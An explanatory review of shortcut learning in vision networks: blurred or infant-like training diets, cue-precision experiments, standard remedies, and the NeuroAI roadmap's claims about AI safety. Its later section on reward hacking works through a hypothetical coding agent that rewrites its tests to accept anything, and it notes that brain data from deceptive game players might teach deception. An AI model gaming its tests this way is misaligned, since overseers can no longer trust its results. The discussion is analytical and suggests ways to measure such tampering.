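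## Networks trained on infant-like or blurred images

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and almost colourless world that becomes sharper and more vivid as they grow. Some researchers imitate this by degrading the pictures at the start of training and gradually restoring them, without changing the network's architecture. This degradation is temporary, whereas a V1-like front end filters every picture in the same way during and after training.

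### Why poor early vision might help

Blurring a photograph of a cat removes the texture of the fur but leaves the outline. A network trained at first only on blurred pictures therefore has to use overall shape. It might continue to do so when it is later trained on sharp pictures, because training changes a network little when the loss is already low.

Part of the inspiration for training networks on blurred images comes from children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. After surgery, these children's vision starts out sharper than a newborn's, so they skip the usual blurry stage. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, cite evidence that such children can tell faces apart by their local features but miss changes in how the features are arranged. However, the children also went without normal vision before surgery, so skipping the blurry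 stage may not be the cause of this difficulty.

Experiments with networks have had mixed results. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019) compared two training schedules. One network trained on blurred images for 250 epochs (passes through the training set), then on a mixture of sharp and blurred images for another 500. The other trained only on the mixture and did significantly better, despite training for less time. When Hermann and colleagues used blur as a random augmentation, ResNet-50's shape bias rose only from 19.5% to 25.2%.

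*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) points out that blurred pictures are harder to classify than sharp ones. A blur-to-sharp schedule therefore differs from the usual training curriculum, which starts with easy examples.

### The developmental visual diet

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and turned them into a schedule for degrading training pictures in three ways, one of which was blur.

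To imitate poor *acuity*, they applied a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of

σ = 4 × (20/600) × *w* / (100 × *x*)

where *w* is the width of the picture in pixels and *x* is acuity on the optician's scale, with normal adult vision (20/20) equal to 1. In a picture 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 pixels at 20/600, a very low acuity, and 0.3 pixels at 20/20.

To imitate poor *contrast sensitivity*, they split each picture into wave patterns and deleted those with less power than

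threshold = *P* × β × (1 − *C*) / max(*t*/λ, 1)

Here *P* is the power of the strongest pattern, *t* is the simulated age in months, and *C* is contrast sensitivity at that age as a fraction of its adult maximum. β sets the threshold at birth, and λ sets how quickly it falls. With β at 0.0001 and *C* close to 0, a pattern disappears if it has less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power.

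For *colour*, they mixed each picture with a grey copy of itself:

new picture = (1 − *S*) × grey copy + *S* × original

*S* rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.

Several ResNet-50s were trained for 300 epochs each on pictures that improved with simulated age, reaching adult quality at 25 years. In the slowest version of this visual diet, one epoch stood for one month, so the pictures reached adult quality only at the end of training. In the fastest, one epoch stood for four months, so they reached it after 75 epochs. All the tests used sharp pictures.

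On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The fastest diet raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. An intermediate version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The slowest reached a shape bias of 90%, close to the adult score of 96%. The diet also raised shape bias on ImageNet and in eight other architectures.

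Lu and colleagues chose the three versions by comparing the accuracy and shape bias of different combinations of settings on a smaller dataset. The settings carried over to the larger datasets, but the same cue-conflict images were used to choose the settings and to run the later tests, so the exact scores may be somewhat inflated.

Lu and colleagues trained a control network on the same mixture of degraded pictures, but with the simulated ages in random order. The network trained in developmental order gave more shape answers than this control in the middle and later parts of training, as well as fewer texture answers, so a drop in texture answers does not fully explain the higher scores.

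### Shapes hidden in scenes

Lu and colleagues also tested networks on IllusionBench, which is closer to the problem of cows on grass. In each of its 6,874 pictures, the parts of a scene, such as a forest or a medieval village, form the outline of an object, such as a dog or a guitar. They counted how often a network named the hidden shape and how often it named the scene.

The ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of the pictures, compared with 36.2% for the network trained on the slowest diet. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures identified it in only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias on the cue-conflict test. The slowest diet also reduced scene answers to 20.1%, compared with about 60% for other networks.

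This is some of the best evidence that the choice of training images can make a network less dependent on the surroundings. But scene answers fell by about 40 percentage points while shape answers rose by only 27.5, so many of the lost scene answers became other kinds of errors. The test also didn't involve a cue that had predicted the label in training, so it doesn't show what the network would do after seeing thousands of cows on grass.

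### Corruptions and attacks

The diet also made networks more robust to the 16 kinds of image corruption that Lu and colleagues tested. At high severity, the network with the intermediate diet was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one on images with noise, blur or weather effects, and three to four times as accurate on corruptions such as pixelation. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since the network had trained on blurred images.

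The diet raised accuracy from 11% to 39% under projected gradient descent, an attack that refines its perturbation over many steps. The attack could change each colour value by at most 0.001. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one step on the usual 255-step scale, far below the strengths in most of the experiments described earlier. Adversarially trained networks resisted computed attacks well, but the diet protected better against random noise and most other corruptions, and training with it took less than a quarter of the time.

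Lu and colleagues also list random noise among their "black-box attacks", but those results concern corruption robustness.

### Which ingredient matters

To find out what produced the shape bias, Lu and colleagues trained networks with only some parts of the diet. Each figure comes from a single network:

| Part of infant vision imitated | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
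| Contrast sensitivity | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Contrast sensitivity had by far the largest effect, although earlier work had focused on blur. Lu and colleagues explain that strong coarse patterns carry an object's global structure, while weak ones carry little more than uniform texture. A contrast threshold removes the weak patterns that blur keeps.

Another, simpler possibility is that the contrast-only network saw fewer pictures with intact texture than the acuity-only network did. Fine patterns in natural photographs usually have much lower contrast than coarse ones, so a contrast threshold also removes a lot of fine detail. It does so for longer than blurring does, because contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity. A fair comparison would match the total amount of fine detail removed in each condition during training.

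Cai and colleagues tested colour, acuity and temporal continuity separately, using networks that learn from video without labels. These networks learn to produce similar internal activity for different versions of the same picture. The training videos showed objects from ten categories, with the camera moving around each object. In the colour condition, pictures went from nearly grey to full colour in five stages. In the acuity condition, blur fell from a standard deviation of 4 pixels to none. In the temporal condition, the network also learned to produce similar activity for neighbouring frames.

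They then trained a simple classifier on top of each network and tested it on clean and corrupted pictures. The corruption error below is the network's error as a share of AlexNet's, averaged over 15 corruptions, so lower is better. These are the results for a ResNet:

| Condition | Corruption error | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| Acuity | 86.9% | 55.8% |
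| Temporal | 86.2% | 60.9% |
| All three | 72.0% | 72.9% |

The order of the stages mattered. In the colour condition, the error rose to 87.3% when the researchers shuffled the stages, to 90.8% when they used full colour throughout, and to 94.1% when colour faded over time instead of increasing. These controls make it unlikely that the benefit came only from a greater variety of pictures.

Of the three conditions, the temporal one is most obviously connected to backgrounds. As the camera circles an object, the wall behind it changes but the object stays in view. Training the network to represent neighbouring frames similarly should therefore favour the object's features over the background's, unless the background also stays the same, as it would if a cow stood in the middle of a large field. Cai and colleagues did not test this. For the separate conditions, they measured only accuracy on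 clean and corrupted images.

The shape tests used networks trained on a longer schedule, which began with the combined diet, continued with standard augmentation, and kept the temporal objective throughout. The training images came from a camera worn on one child's head. Compared with standard training, the shape score rose by 9.3, 4.0, 0.1 and 4.7 percentage points in four types of network, but the test images came from only three categories. The score is the number of shape answers divided by the number of images in a set that is the same for every network, so giving fewer texture answers does not by itself raise it. On silhouettes, where guessing would give 33%, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 62.2% in one network but fell from 54.4% to 41.1% in another.

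In a few of Cai and colleagues' comparisons, standard training gave better accuracy on clean pictures, but the diet gave a lower or similar corruption error. They say this suggests "reduced shortcut learning", but the corruptions leave cues such as grass in place, so the result isn't evidence that the networks rely less on those cues.

### Blurring the pictures only at test time

Lu and colleagues tested their networks on sharp pictures, so the gains must come from something the networks learned. But a network can score just as high without learning anything new. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test pictures given to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large open version of CLIP, without changing its weights.

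Besides shape bias, they measured *error consistency*, which is how far a network and a person get the same pictures wrong, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A network and a person agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If the network is right on 80% of pictures and the person on 70%, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. If they actually agree on 76%, their error consistency is (0.76 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.37.

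The researchers used pictures from 17 experiments, including cue-conflict images, silhouettes and various distortions. These are the results with a blur of 2.5 pixels:

| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on the unusual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

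Blur closed more than half of the gap in error consistency and the whole gap in shape bias. It also reduced accuracy to the human level, which partly explains the gain in error consistency, because a network that makes almost no errors cannot share many with people. Wolff and colleagues describe this trade-off and calculate that error consistency on these pictures approaches 0 as accuracy approaches 100%.

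The proposed explanation is that people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly to make full use of fine detail. The best blur roughly matches human contrast sensitivity at that duration, and a filter based directly on measured human sensitivity did almost as well, at 0.365. If this explanation is right, people and networks differ in such experiments partly because they received different information.

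Wolff and colleagues also blurred the input to an ordinary ResNet-101 by 3 pixels and got a shape bias of 80%. This is within the 70% to 90% range that Lu and colleagues got by training ResNet-50s on the diet, although the networks' training data differed. The diet may have trained those networks to ignore fine detail, which would make it a learned version of the same filter. Showing blurred IllusionBench pictures to an ordinary network would test this. If it found the hidden shapes about as often as the diet-trained network did, the diet would have no advantage over blurring on that benchmark.

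Blurring images, like adding a V1-like front end, can reduce a network's reliance only on the cues it removes. A blur of 2.5 pixels barely affects the colour of a pasture, so a network could still use that colour as a shortcut.

### Making the cue less reliable

Training on infant-like or blurred images changes how visible a cue is, but not how often it predicts the right label. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of change directly in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They assigned a texture to each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and laid a texture over every picture. Each picture got its own class's texture with probability *p*, which they call the *cue precision*, and another class's texture otherwise.

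The information that the texture gives about the label, in bits, is

information = log₂ *K* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1)]

where *K* is the number of classes. With ten classes, the texture gives no information at *p* = 0.10, about 1.7 bits at *p* = 0.75, and the full 3.3 bits at *p* = 1.

Their first CIFAR-10 experiment used *frozen encoders*, networks whose weights stay fixed while a simple classifier learns to read their output. The seven encoders included raw pixels for comparison, ResNets, Transformers and OpenCLIP. Park and colleagues changed only the pictures on which the classifier trained, and averaged the results over the encoders:

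| Training pictures for the classifier | Matched accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Rate of choosing the texture's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.10 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| *p* = 0.50 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| *p* = 0.75 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| *p* = 1 | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| *p* = 1, degraded | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% |

Most of the drop in object recognition on the conflict pictures occurred between *p* = 0.75 and *p* = 1. When a quarter of the training pictures had a misleading texture, the classifier still recognised the object in almost half of the conflict pictures. When none did, it mostly followed the texture, even though the encoders were identical. Neural alignment has the same problem, since a final layer trained on aligned representations can still learn to rely on a shortcut.

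The bottom row, which matters most for infant-like training, shows the classifier trained on degraded pictures in which the texture still always matched the label. Its conflict accuracy was 5.6%, even lower than with clear pictures. When Park and colleagues removed the texture at test time, it scored only 12.9%, close to guessing. It had learned very little about the objects because the degradation had hidden the core feature more than the texture cue.

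Lower general accuracy does not explain the difference. With one of the Transformers as the encoder, training at *p* = 0.50 and training on degraded pictures gave almost the same matched accuracy (89.4% and 89.1%), but conflict accuracies of 72.5% and 3.7%.

Making the texture itself fainter did raise conflict accuracy at *p* = 1, from 7.8% with the strongest overlay to 28.2% with the weakest. Even the weakest overlay still lowered accuracy substantially, since the same overlay at *p* = 0.10 gave 70.4%.

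### How quickly later training undoes the benefit

In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained whole networks, a small CNN and an 18-layer ResNet, first at a chosen cue precision and then on pictures in which the texture was highly predictive. The table shows conflict accuracy:

| First stage of training | Before the second stage | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.10 | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
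| *p* = 0.75 | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| *p* = 1, degraded | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A single epoch of shortcut-rich training removed most of the benefit of starting with an uninformative texture. The rate of choosing the texture's label rose from 6.8% to 82.7% in that epoch and later reached 100%.

The benefit lasted longer in easier tasks. On textured handwritten digits, a small CNN that started at *p* = 0.25 still had a conflict accuracy of 63.3% after one epoch of biased training. With artificial shapes, a small CNN trained first on random textures reached 81.2%, compared with 5.6% after normal training. These tasks are much simpler than recognising animals in photographs, so the CIFAR-10 result is probably the better guide to what would happen with cows.

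The texture overlays are artificial, and few natural cues predict the label every time, so ordinary photographs may undo the effects of a visual diet more slowly. The fastest diet in the experiments by Lu and colleagues presumably left 225 epochs of training on adult-quality pictures, yet the network ended with a shape bias of 70%. Shape was also a good predictor of the label in those photographs, so the network could keep using it with little loss of accuracy.

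### What this means for grass

Training on infant-like or blurred images can reduce shortcut learning if it hides a spurious cue while the network learns to use something else, which depends on the cue. In a photo of a cow on grass, blurring early in training hides fur and fine blades of grass but leaves the broad green area below the cow. Removing colour might work better, but only if nearly all of it is removed.

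The greenness classifier from earlier illustrates this. In the first stage of the colour condition designed by Cai and colleagues, pictures keep as little as 20% of their colour. A grey picture has a greenness of 0, so at 20% colour, typical scores fall from 0.30 to 0.06 for pastures and from 0.05 to 0.01 for beaches. A classifier with its threshold lowered from 0.175 to 0.035 would be just as accurate as before, although a real network may be slower to adopt a cue that is five times weaker. In the diet designed by Lu and colleagues, pictures start with no colour, so greenness is useless at first and becomes available later.

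By then, the network may have learned to recognise the cow's body. But if the later training pictures still show nearly every cow on grass, the network can still switch to using the grass or combine the two cues. Park and colleagues conclude that researchers have to keep grass an unreliable cue throughout later training, for instance by including enough cows on beaches. Someone who downloads a diet-trained network and fine-tunes it on ordinary farm photographs could therefore lose the benefit without noticing, because accuracy on cows in pastures would stay high.

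## How the argument is used in NeuroAI and AI safety

NeuroAI researchers use findings about brains to improve AI, and some think brain data could make AI systems safer as well as more capable. Mineault and colleagues argue for this in detail in their 2024 roadmap for neuroscientists and funders of AI safety research. Reliance on shortcuts is one of the problems they hope to solve.

### The case in the roadmap

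Mineault and colleagues observe that people cope well with conditions very different from any they have met before, explore the world safely, and cooperate. They attribute these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, so an AI system that copied the right parts of the brain might have them too.

They sort safety problems using a framework that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018:

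- *Robustness* means responding safely to unexpected inputs.
- *Specification* means getting a system to do what people meant, even if their instructions were ambiguous.
- *Assurance* means being able to check that a system works as intended.

The roadmap mentions shortcuts in several places. Its chapter on sensory systems lists them as a weakness of AI perception, alongside vulnerability to attacks. Its discussion of specification also mentions them alongside *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure.

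Three of the eight proposals are the most relevant to shortcut learning. One is to build "digital twins" of sensory systems, which are networks that predict how neurons respond to new stimuli, and study how they form robust representations. Another is to fine-tune AI systems on brain data. The third, from the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, is an "evolutionary curriculum" in which AI systems would master sensing and movement before abstract reasoning, as animals did.

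Zador suggests that brain-inspired representations might prevent errors such as a network labelling a cow on sand as a camel. He calls this an "alien error", one that a person would not make. He argues that animals give backgrounds little weight because their vision evolved to pick out predators, prey and mates. However, people do use backgrounds to recognise objects, so they differ from networks in how much they rely on them.

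### Fine-tuning on brain data

The argument for fine-tuning on brain data is that a person's answers show little about how the person reached them, so a network trained only on the answers can learn to copy them using a shortcut and then fail on new kinds of input. *Process supervision* trains a system on the steps that lead to an answer as well as on the answer. Mineault and colleagues propose *brain-informed process supervision*, which uses brain recordings as evidence of those steps.

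They expect it to help most where people find it hard to label examples or explain what they do, as with moral judgements or avoiding a car accident. It might also help where the quantity of interest is a mental state that behaviour can hide, such as intent or sycophancy. They sketch three versions:

- A vision or language model could match people's brain responses to the same pictures or stories, as in neural alignment.
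- A language model could generate hidden "brain tokens", which stand for a person's brain activity during difficult reasoning, before writing its answer.
- A program that searches through possible moves in a game could learn to consider each move about as often as neural activity suggests that a person does.

Some behavioural data can have a similar effect and cost less to collect. Mineault and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Linsley and colleagues that used ClickMe, a dataset in which people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. Networks trained to focus on the same parts relied less on brittle fine detail and were more robust to ℓ2 attacks. They also matched IT neurons better, even though they were trained on clicks rather than neural data. A fair test of brain data would therefore compare it with click data.

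In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues are most positive about feasibility in vision, where they count better generalisation among the benefits already demonstrated. Much less work has been done on language. Because recordings are noisy, they think improving large models would probably take at least tens of hours of recording from each of a few people, and ideally hundreds. They write that before collecting this much data, researchers should establish that it adds something behavioural data cannot. They suggest that neural data might provide information that is impossible to get from behaviour, or more bits per dollar.

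The second is hard to meet. In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues use an estimate that people convey about 10 bits per second through many kinds of behaviour. Among the brain-reading systems they survey, electrodes in the brain reach about 7 to 13 bits per second and fMRI reaches up to 7. EEG reaches only 1.3 in one spelling system but about 17 in another, which relies on the brain's response to flickering images, a technique they consider less relevant to fine-tuning. If an hour of scanning cost $500 and an hour of a crowd worker's time cost $15 (both prices are invented), fMRI at 7 bits per second would provide about 50 bits per dollar, while behaviour at 10 bits per second would provide 2,400.

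These rates are also little evidence about hidden mental states, because most come from tasks such as decoding handwriting, speech or pictures, where the person could have reported the same information. A system that decodes someone's spelling at 7 bits per second may reveal nothing about whether that person intends to deceive.

Mineault and colleagues recommend first showing that fine-tuning a large language model on existing fMRI data is feasible. They then want researchers to record people for at least ten hours each during moral and social decisions, preferably in games that players find motivating, such as Diplomacy and poker. They also recommend publishing the data in formats that machine-learning researchers can use, and developing less invasive recording methods that exceed 10 bits per second. Good Diplomacy and poker players deceive each other, so a model trained on their brain activity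 might learn to deceive.

### The authors' own reservations

Mineault and colleagues describe a "rather narrow *direct* path" from neural data to more robust networks, because in simulations with an artificial teacher, matching internal activity added little to adversarial training and stopped helping when the activity was noisy. They are more hopeful that understanding how brains form robust representations could inspire new algorithms.

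They also say that no current theory explains why brain-trained networks are robust. The recordings contain responses only to clean pictures, so it is puzzling that training on them improves accuracy on altered ones. The roadmap mentions low-frequency features as a partial explanation, but the later experiments by Shao, Ren and colleagues suggest that these features account for only a small part of the gain. Without a theory, it is hard to predict whether the benefit would extend from noisy pictures to misleading backgrounds.

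Most of the experiments in the roadmap compare a brain-trained network with an undefended one. Mineault and colleagues also think that a comparison with the best existing defences would be more relevant to AI safety. They add that they had not yet seen brain data used for fine-tuning in a way directly relevant to safety.

The roadmap also acknowledges that humans are an odd model for safe AI, since people wage war, favour their own group and use mental shortcuts that leave them open to manipulation. It therefore recommends copying selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, and leaving out the flaws. Neural alignment makes this selection difficult. Researchers can choose which brain region to match, but the brain loss trains a network to match whatever that region does, including any response to the grass behind a cow.

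*NeuroAI for AI safety a differential path*, the roadmap's own summary, calls it a "common and justified criticism" that neuroscience has moved too slowly to affect AI. It estimates that the number of neurons that electrodes can record at once doubles every 5.2 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, computing power grows by a factor of between about 75 and 1,350 in the time it takes the number of recorded neurons to double.

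They reply that recording is improving, that computing for virtual experiments has become much cheaper, and that the work would benefit neuroscience and medicine even if it did little for AI safety. The last point is a good reason to fund neuroscience, but it has no bearing on whether brain data reduce shortcut learning.

### From perception to reward hacking

The roadmap makes two claims about brain data. The first is that the data can improve perception, for instance by making a network recognise a cow wherever it stands. The second is that the data can make an agent pursue the intended task instead of gaming the measure of success. Evidence for the first claim is at best indirect evidence for the second, because an agent can perceive everything correctly and still game the measure.

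Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 if the program it is repairing passes its tests. Fixing the code works 70% of the time, while rewriting the tests to accept anything works 99% of the time, so an agent that maximises its expected reward will rewrite the tests. If training on brain data made the agent better at understanding code, fixing the code might work 85% of the time, but rewriting the tests would still have the higher expected reward. The agent might also become better at finding the tests.

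Changing the reward would work better in this example. If reviewers caught 80% of the rewritten tests and the agent lost 0.5 each time, the expected reward for rewriting them would fall to 0.99 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59, which is less than the reward for an honest repair.

It makes sense to list shortcut learning and reward hacking together because in both, training rewards a substitute for what people want. They overlap most when the reward comes from a neural network trained to predict human ratings. If longer answers received better ratings in its training data, that network may use length as a spurious cue, and an agent trained on its scores will learn to write long answers. Better representations in the scoring network could then reduce reward hacking. This seems the most plausible way for brain data to help, but it would not stop an agent from rewriting tests.

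The usual tests of image classifiers do not cover reward hacking, such as a coding agent tampering with the tests used to score it. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels and cannot change the test, so its accuracy on images with conflicting cues measures which cues it uses. To learn whether brain data reduces tampering, experimenters would need to give coding agents tasks in which tampering scores better than honest work, and count how often each agent tampers. They would have to compare an agent trained on brain data with one trained on shuffled recordings and one trained on neither. Mineault and colleagues name reward hacking as a problem but do not measure it.

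The closest existing evidence is the inconclusive attempt, described earlier, to improve models' moral judgement with fMRI data. The recordings came from people who read short scenarios and rated the morality of the actions in them on a four-point scale. Mineault and colleagues suggest that too little data may explain the lack of a clear benefit, and the researchers behind the attempt do not regard it as strong evidence that the approach cannot work.

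The design has two limitations that more data would not fix. First, the researchers had the participants' ratings as well as their brain scans, but they did not test whether the ratings alone would have improved the models, so they could not have told whether a gain required brain data. Second, the moral questions were multiple-choice. A model that answers them well can identify which actions people disapprove of, but it might still take those actions when they bring a higher reward.

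Two studies of language models leave the same gap, because neither gave a model a chance to raise its score by cheating. Merlin and Toneva cite the roadmap for the idea that brain-aligned language models may be safer and more trustworthy, but their experiments measured linguistic competence. Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy on reasoning problems.

### Ordinary remedies

Machine-learning researchers have several methods for reducing shortcut learning without brain data. Most of these methods require *group labels*, which record both the class of a picture and whether the picture contains the spurious cue.

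Researchers can balance the data by discarding pictures until every group is the same size, for instance by keeping only as many cows on grass as cows on beaches. Grass then no longer predicts the label. This method needs a group label for every picture used, and it wastes data when some groups are small.

**Group-robust optimisation.** This method keeps all the pictures but trains the network to do well on its worst group:

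minimise over the network's weights: max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)

If the loss is 0.1 for cows on grass and 2.0 for cows on beaches, training concentrates on the cows on beaches. The method needs group labels throughout the training set. It can also fail with large networks, which may memorise the training examples that lack the shortcut, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. The loss on cows on beaches then falls to nearly zero, so training no longer concentrates on them, even though the network still fails on new beach pictures.

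In last-layer retraining, researchers freeze the network's features and train a new final layer on a small balanced dataset. This takes very little computing power, but it works only if the frozen features already contain enough information about the core feature.

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented in April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues compared balancing and last-layer retraining with their own method. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that represents another network's activity using many units, few of which are active at once. They found the 1% of these units whose activity correlated most strongly with the spurious cue, set them to zero and converted the result back into the original network's activity. The original final layer then classified the picture without retraining.

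They used two datasets. One was Waterbirds, in which 95% of the training pictures of each kind of bird had the usual background. The other contained photographs of skin tumours, in which coloured bandages appeared in half of the benign cases and only 0.5% of the malignant ones. A network that used bandages as a shortcut would therefore tend to label a bandaged malignant tumour as benign. These are the worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50, with either 25 or 200 labeled pictures per group:

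| Method | Waterbirds, 25 | Waterbirds, 200 | Skin tumours, 25 | Skin tumours, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.0% | 76.2% | 27.7% | 58.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 78.4% | 83.4% | 20.6% | 73.0% |
| Muting cue-related units | 83.3% | 83.6% | 74.9% | 74.8% |

With 25 labels per group, retraining the last layer on the tumour pictures was worse than leaving it unchanged, presumably because 100 pictures are too few to fit the layer well. Muting worked almost as well with 25 labels as with 200. It even worked when the labeled pictures came from only one class, such as benign tumours with and without bandages. However, for AlexNet on Waterbirds with 200 labels per group, muting reached 50.3%, compared with 72.1% for balanced data.

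**Broader pre-training.** A network can also learn its features from something more informative than class labels, such as text. This requires a large set of paired images and text and much more computing power, but no group labels.

In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) tested how much networks rely on shortcuts by adding symbols to chest X-rays, with a different symbol for each of five diagnoses. The researchers marked 90% of the training X-rays, and nine out of ten of those had the correct symbols for their diagnoses. One network learned from diagnosis labels, while another learned to match each X-ray with its written report, as CLIP does with pictures and captions. Both then trained further on roughly 2,200 unmarked, labeled X-rays.

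The scores are the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5:

| First stage of training | No symbols | Symbols on X-rays with the disease | Symbols on X-rays without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis labels | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Written reports | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

With misleading symbols, the label-trained network got the order wrong almost every time. The report-trained network did better than chance, although misleading symbols still lowered its score.

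Part of the difference between the two networks could come from retraining the last layer rather than from pre-training on reports. For the second stage, Palepu and Beam gave the report-trained network a new final layer, while the other network kept one that had learned to use the symbols. Before that stage, the report-trained network scored 0.165 with misleading symbols and the other scored 0.001, so the report-trained network had also learned the shortcut, though somewhat less completely.

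The proposed explanation for the result is that an X-ray report contains much more than a yes-or-no label, so training a network to match the report weakens the association between a symbol and the answer. The case for brain data is similar, because a brain recording is also a richer target than a label, but hospitals already have written reports for many X-rays.

### A comparison that seems to be missing

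Neither Ahsan's team nor Palepu and Beam tested a brain-aligned network. Experiments on neural alignment have mostly used undefended networks or adversarial training as baselines, so there seems to be no direct comparison between neural alignment and the remedies above.

Waterbirds would be a convenient first test. Researchers could align a ResNet-50 with recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex and compare its worst-group accuracy with the 83% that muting achieved using 100 group labels. A person could probably write those labels in a few minutes, so alignment would have to offer some further benefit to justify the effort.

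Neural alignment might reduce shortcut learning when combined with last-layer retraining. Alignment changes a network's features, but the final layer can still rely on the background. Retraining that layer can correct this, but only by using information the features already contain. Researchers could retrain the last layer of an aligned network, an ordinary network and a shuffled control on the same balanced pictures. If the aligned network did best, that would indicate that its features contain more usable information about the birds.

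### Shortcuts that nobody has listed

Supporters of brain-based methods can reply that group labels help only with cues that someone has already noticed. Zador, in his chapter of the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, calls correcting alien errors one at a time "an unwinnable game of whack-a-mole". Developers can collect pictures of cows on beaches, but they cannot anticipate every unusual scene a self-driving car will meet. Evolution has shaped animals to cope with a wide range of conditions, so a method that transferred this ability to a network would not need a list of shortcuts.

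The best argument for continuing the research is that neural alignment might reduce shortcut learning without anyone having to list the shortcuts first. Group labels do require such a list, which is a real weakness. But nobody has shown that neural alignment avoids it. In the experiment on photographs of rooms, Lin and colleagues used voxel patterns that they knew to be less sensitive to the shortcut cues, so they still had to know the cues in advance. Pre-training on text also needs no list, so the advantage would not be unique to neural alignment.

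Experimenters could test this claim by planting three cues in the same training pictures, such as a background, a tint and a small symbol in one corner, and providing group labels only for the background. They could then compare conflict accuracy for the tint and the symbol after last-layer retraining, neural alignment and pre-training on text. The reply would have direct support if the aligned network relied least on the two unlabeled cues and a shuffled control did not. The results might differ between the tint and the symbol, since people tend to overlook small local details but notice an object's overall colour.

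### Programmes and criticism since 2024

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) continues the programme with a proposal to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products, directly on human brain data. Because neuroimaging data are scarce, it recommends saving them for the training steps where they are most valuable. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) adopts the roadmap's term "brain-informed process supervision" and describes it as a way to "inject" biological robustness into AI. It cites the speech models that Moussa and colleagues tuned on fMRI data, but those experiments did not test whether the models relied less on a spurious cue.

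Other researchers emphasize design more than neural recordings. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) argues for adding actions, compositional structure and episodic memory to foundation models to make them safer and easier to interpret. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap based on an August 2025 US National Science Foundation workshop, names learning that produces brittle systems as one of three main gaps in current AI. The principles it recommends include learning at several timescales and predicting the results of one's own actions. An agent that can walk around a cow, or see it move from grass to sand, has evidence that the animal and the ground are separate, whereas a network trained on still photographs has to infer this from whatever combinations of animal and ground its data contain.

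Zador also addresses goals in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, suggesting that the cooperative instincts of social animals, and the way people used them in domestication, could inspire methods for aligning AI. This idea is more closely related to reward hacking than work on visual cortex is. However, breeders domesticated animals by selecting for behaviour over many generations, so domestication is not evidence that copying neural activity would have the same effect.

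*Bounded Alignment* (2025) shares the aim of building more brain-like AI and praises the detail of the 2024 roadmap. It calls the roadmap's methods, such as fine-tuning on large amounts of brain data, "theoretically compelling" but "rather ambitious" for the current state of neuroscience and machine learning. This objection is about feasibility, and even with unlimited recordings, researchers would still need to test whether the resulting networks ignore grass when they classify cows and whether the resulting agents avoid tampering with their tests.
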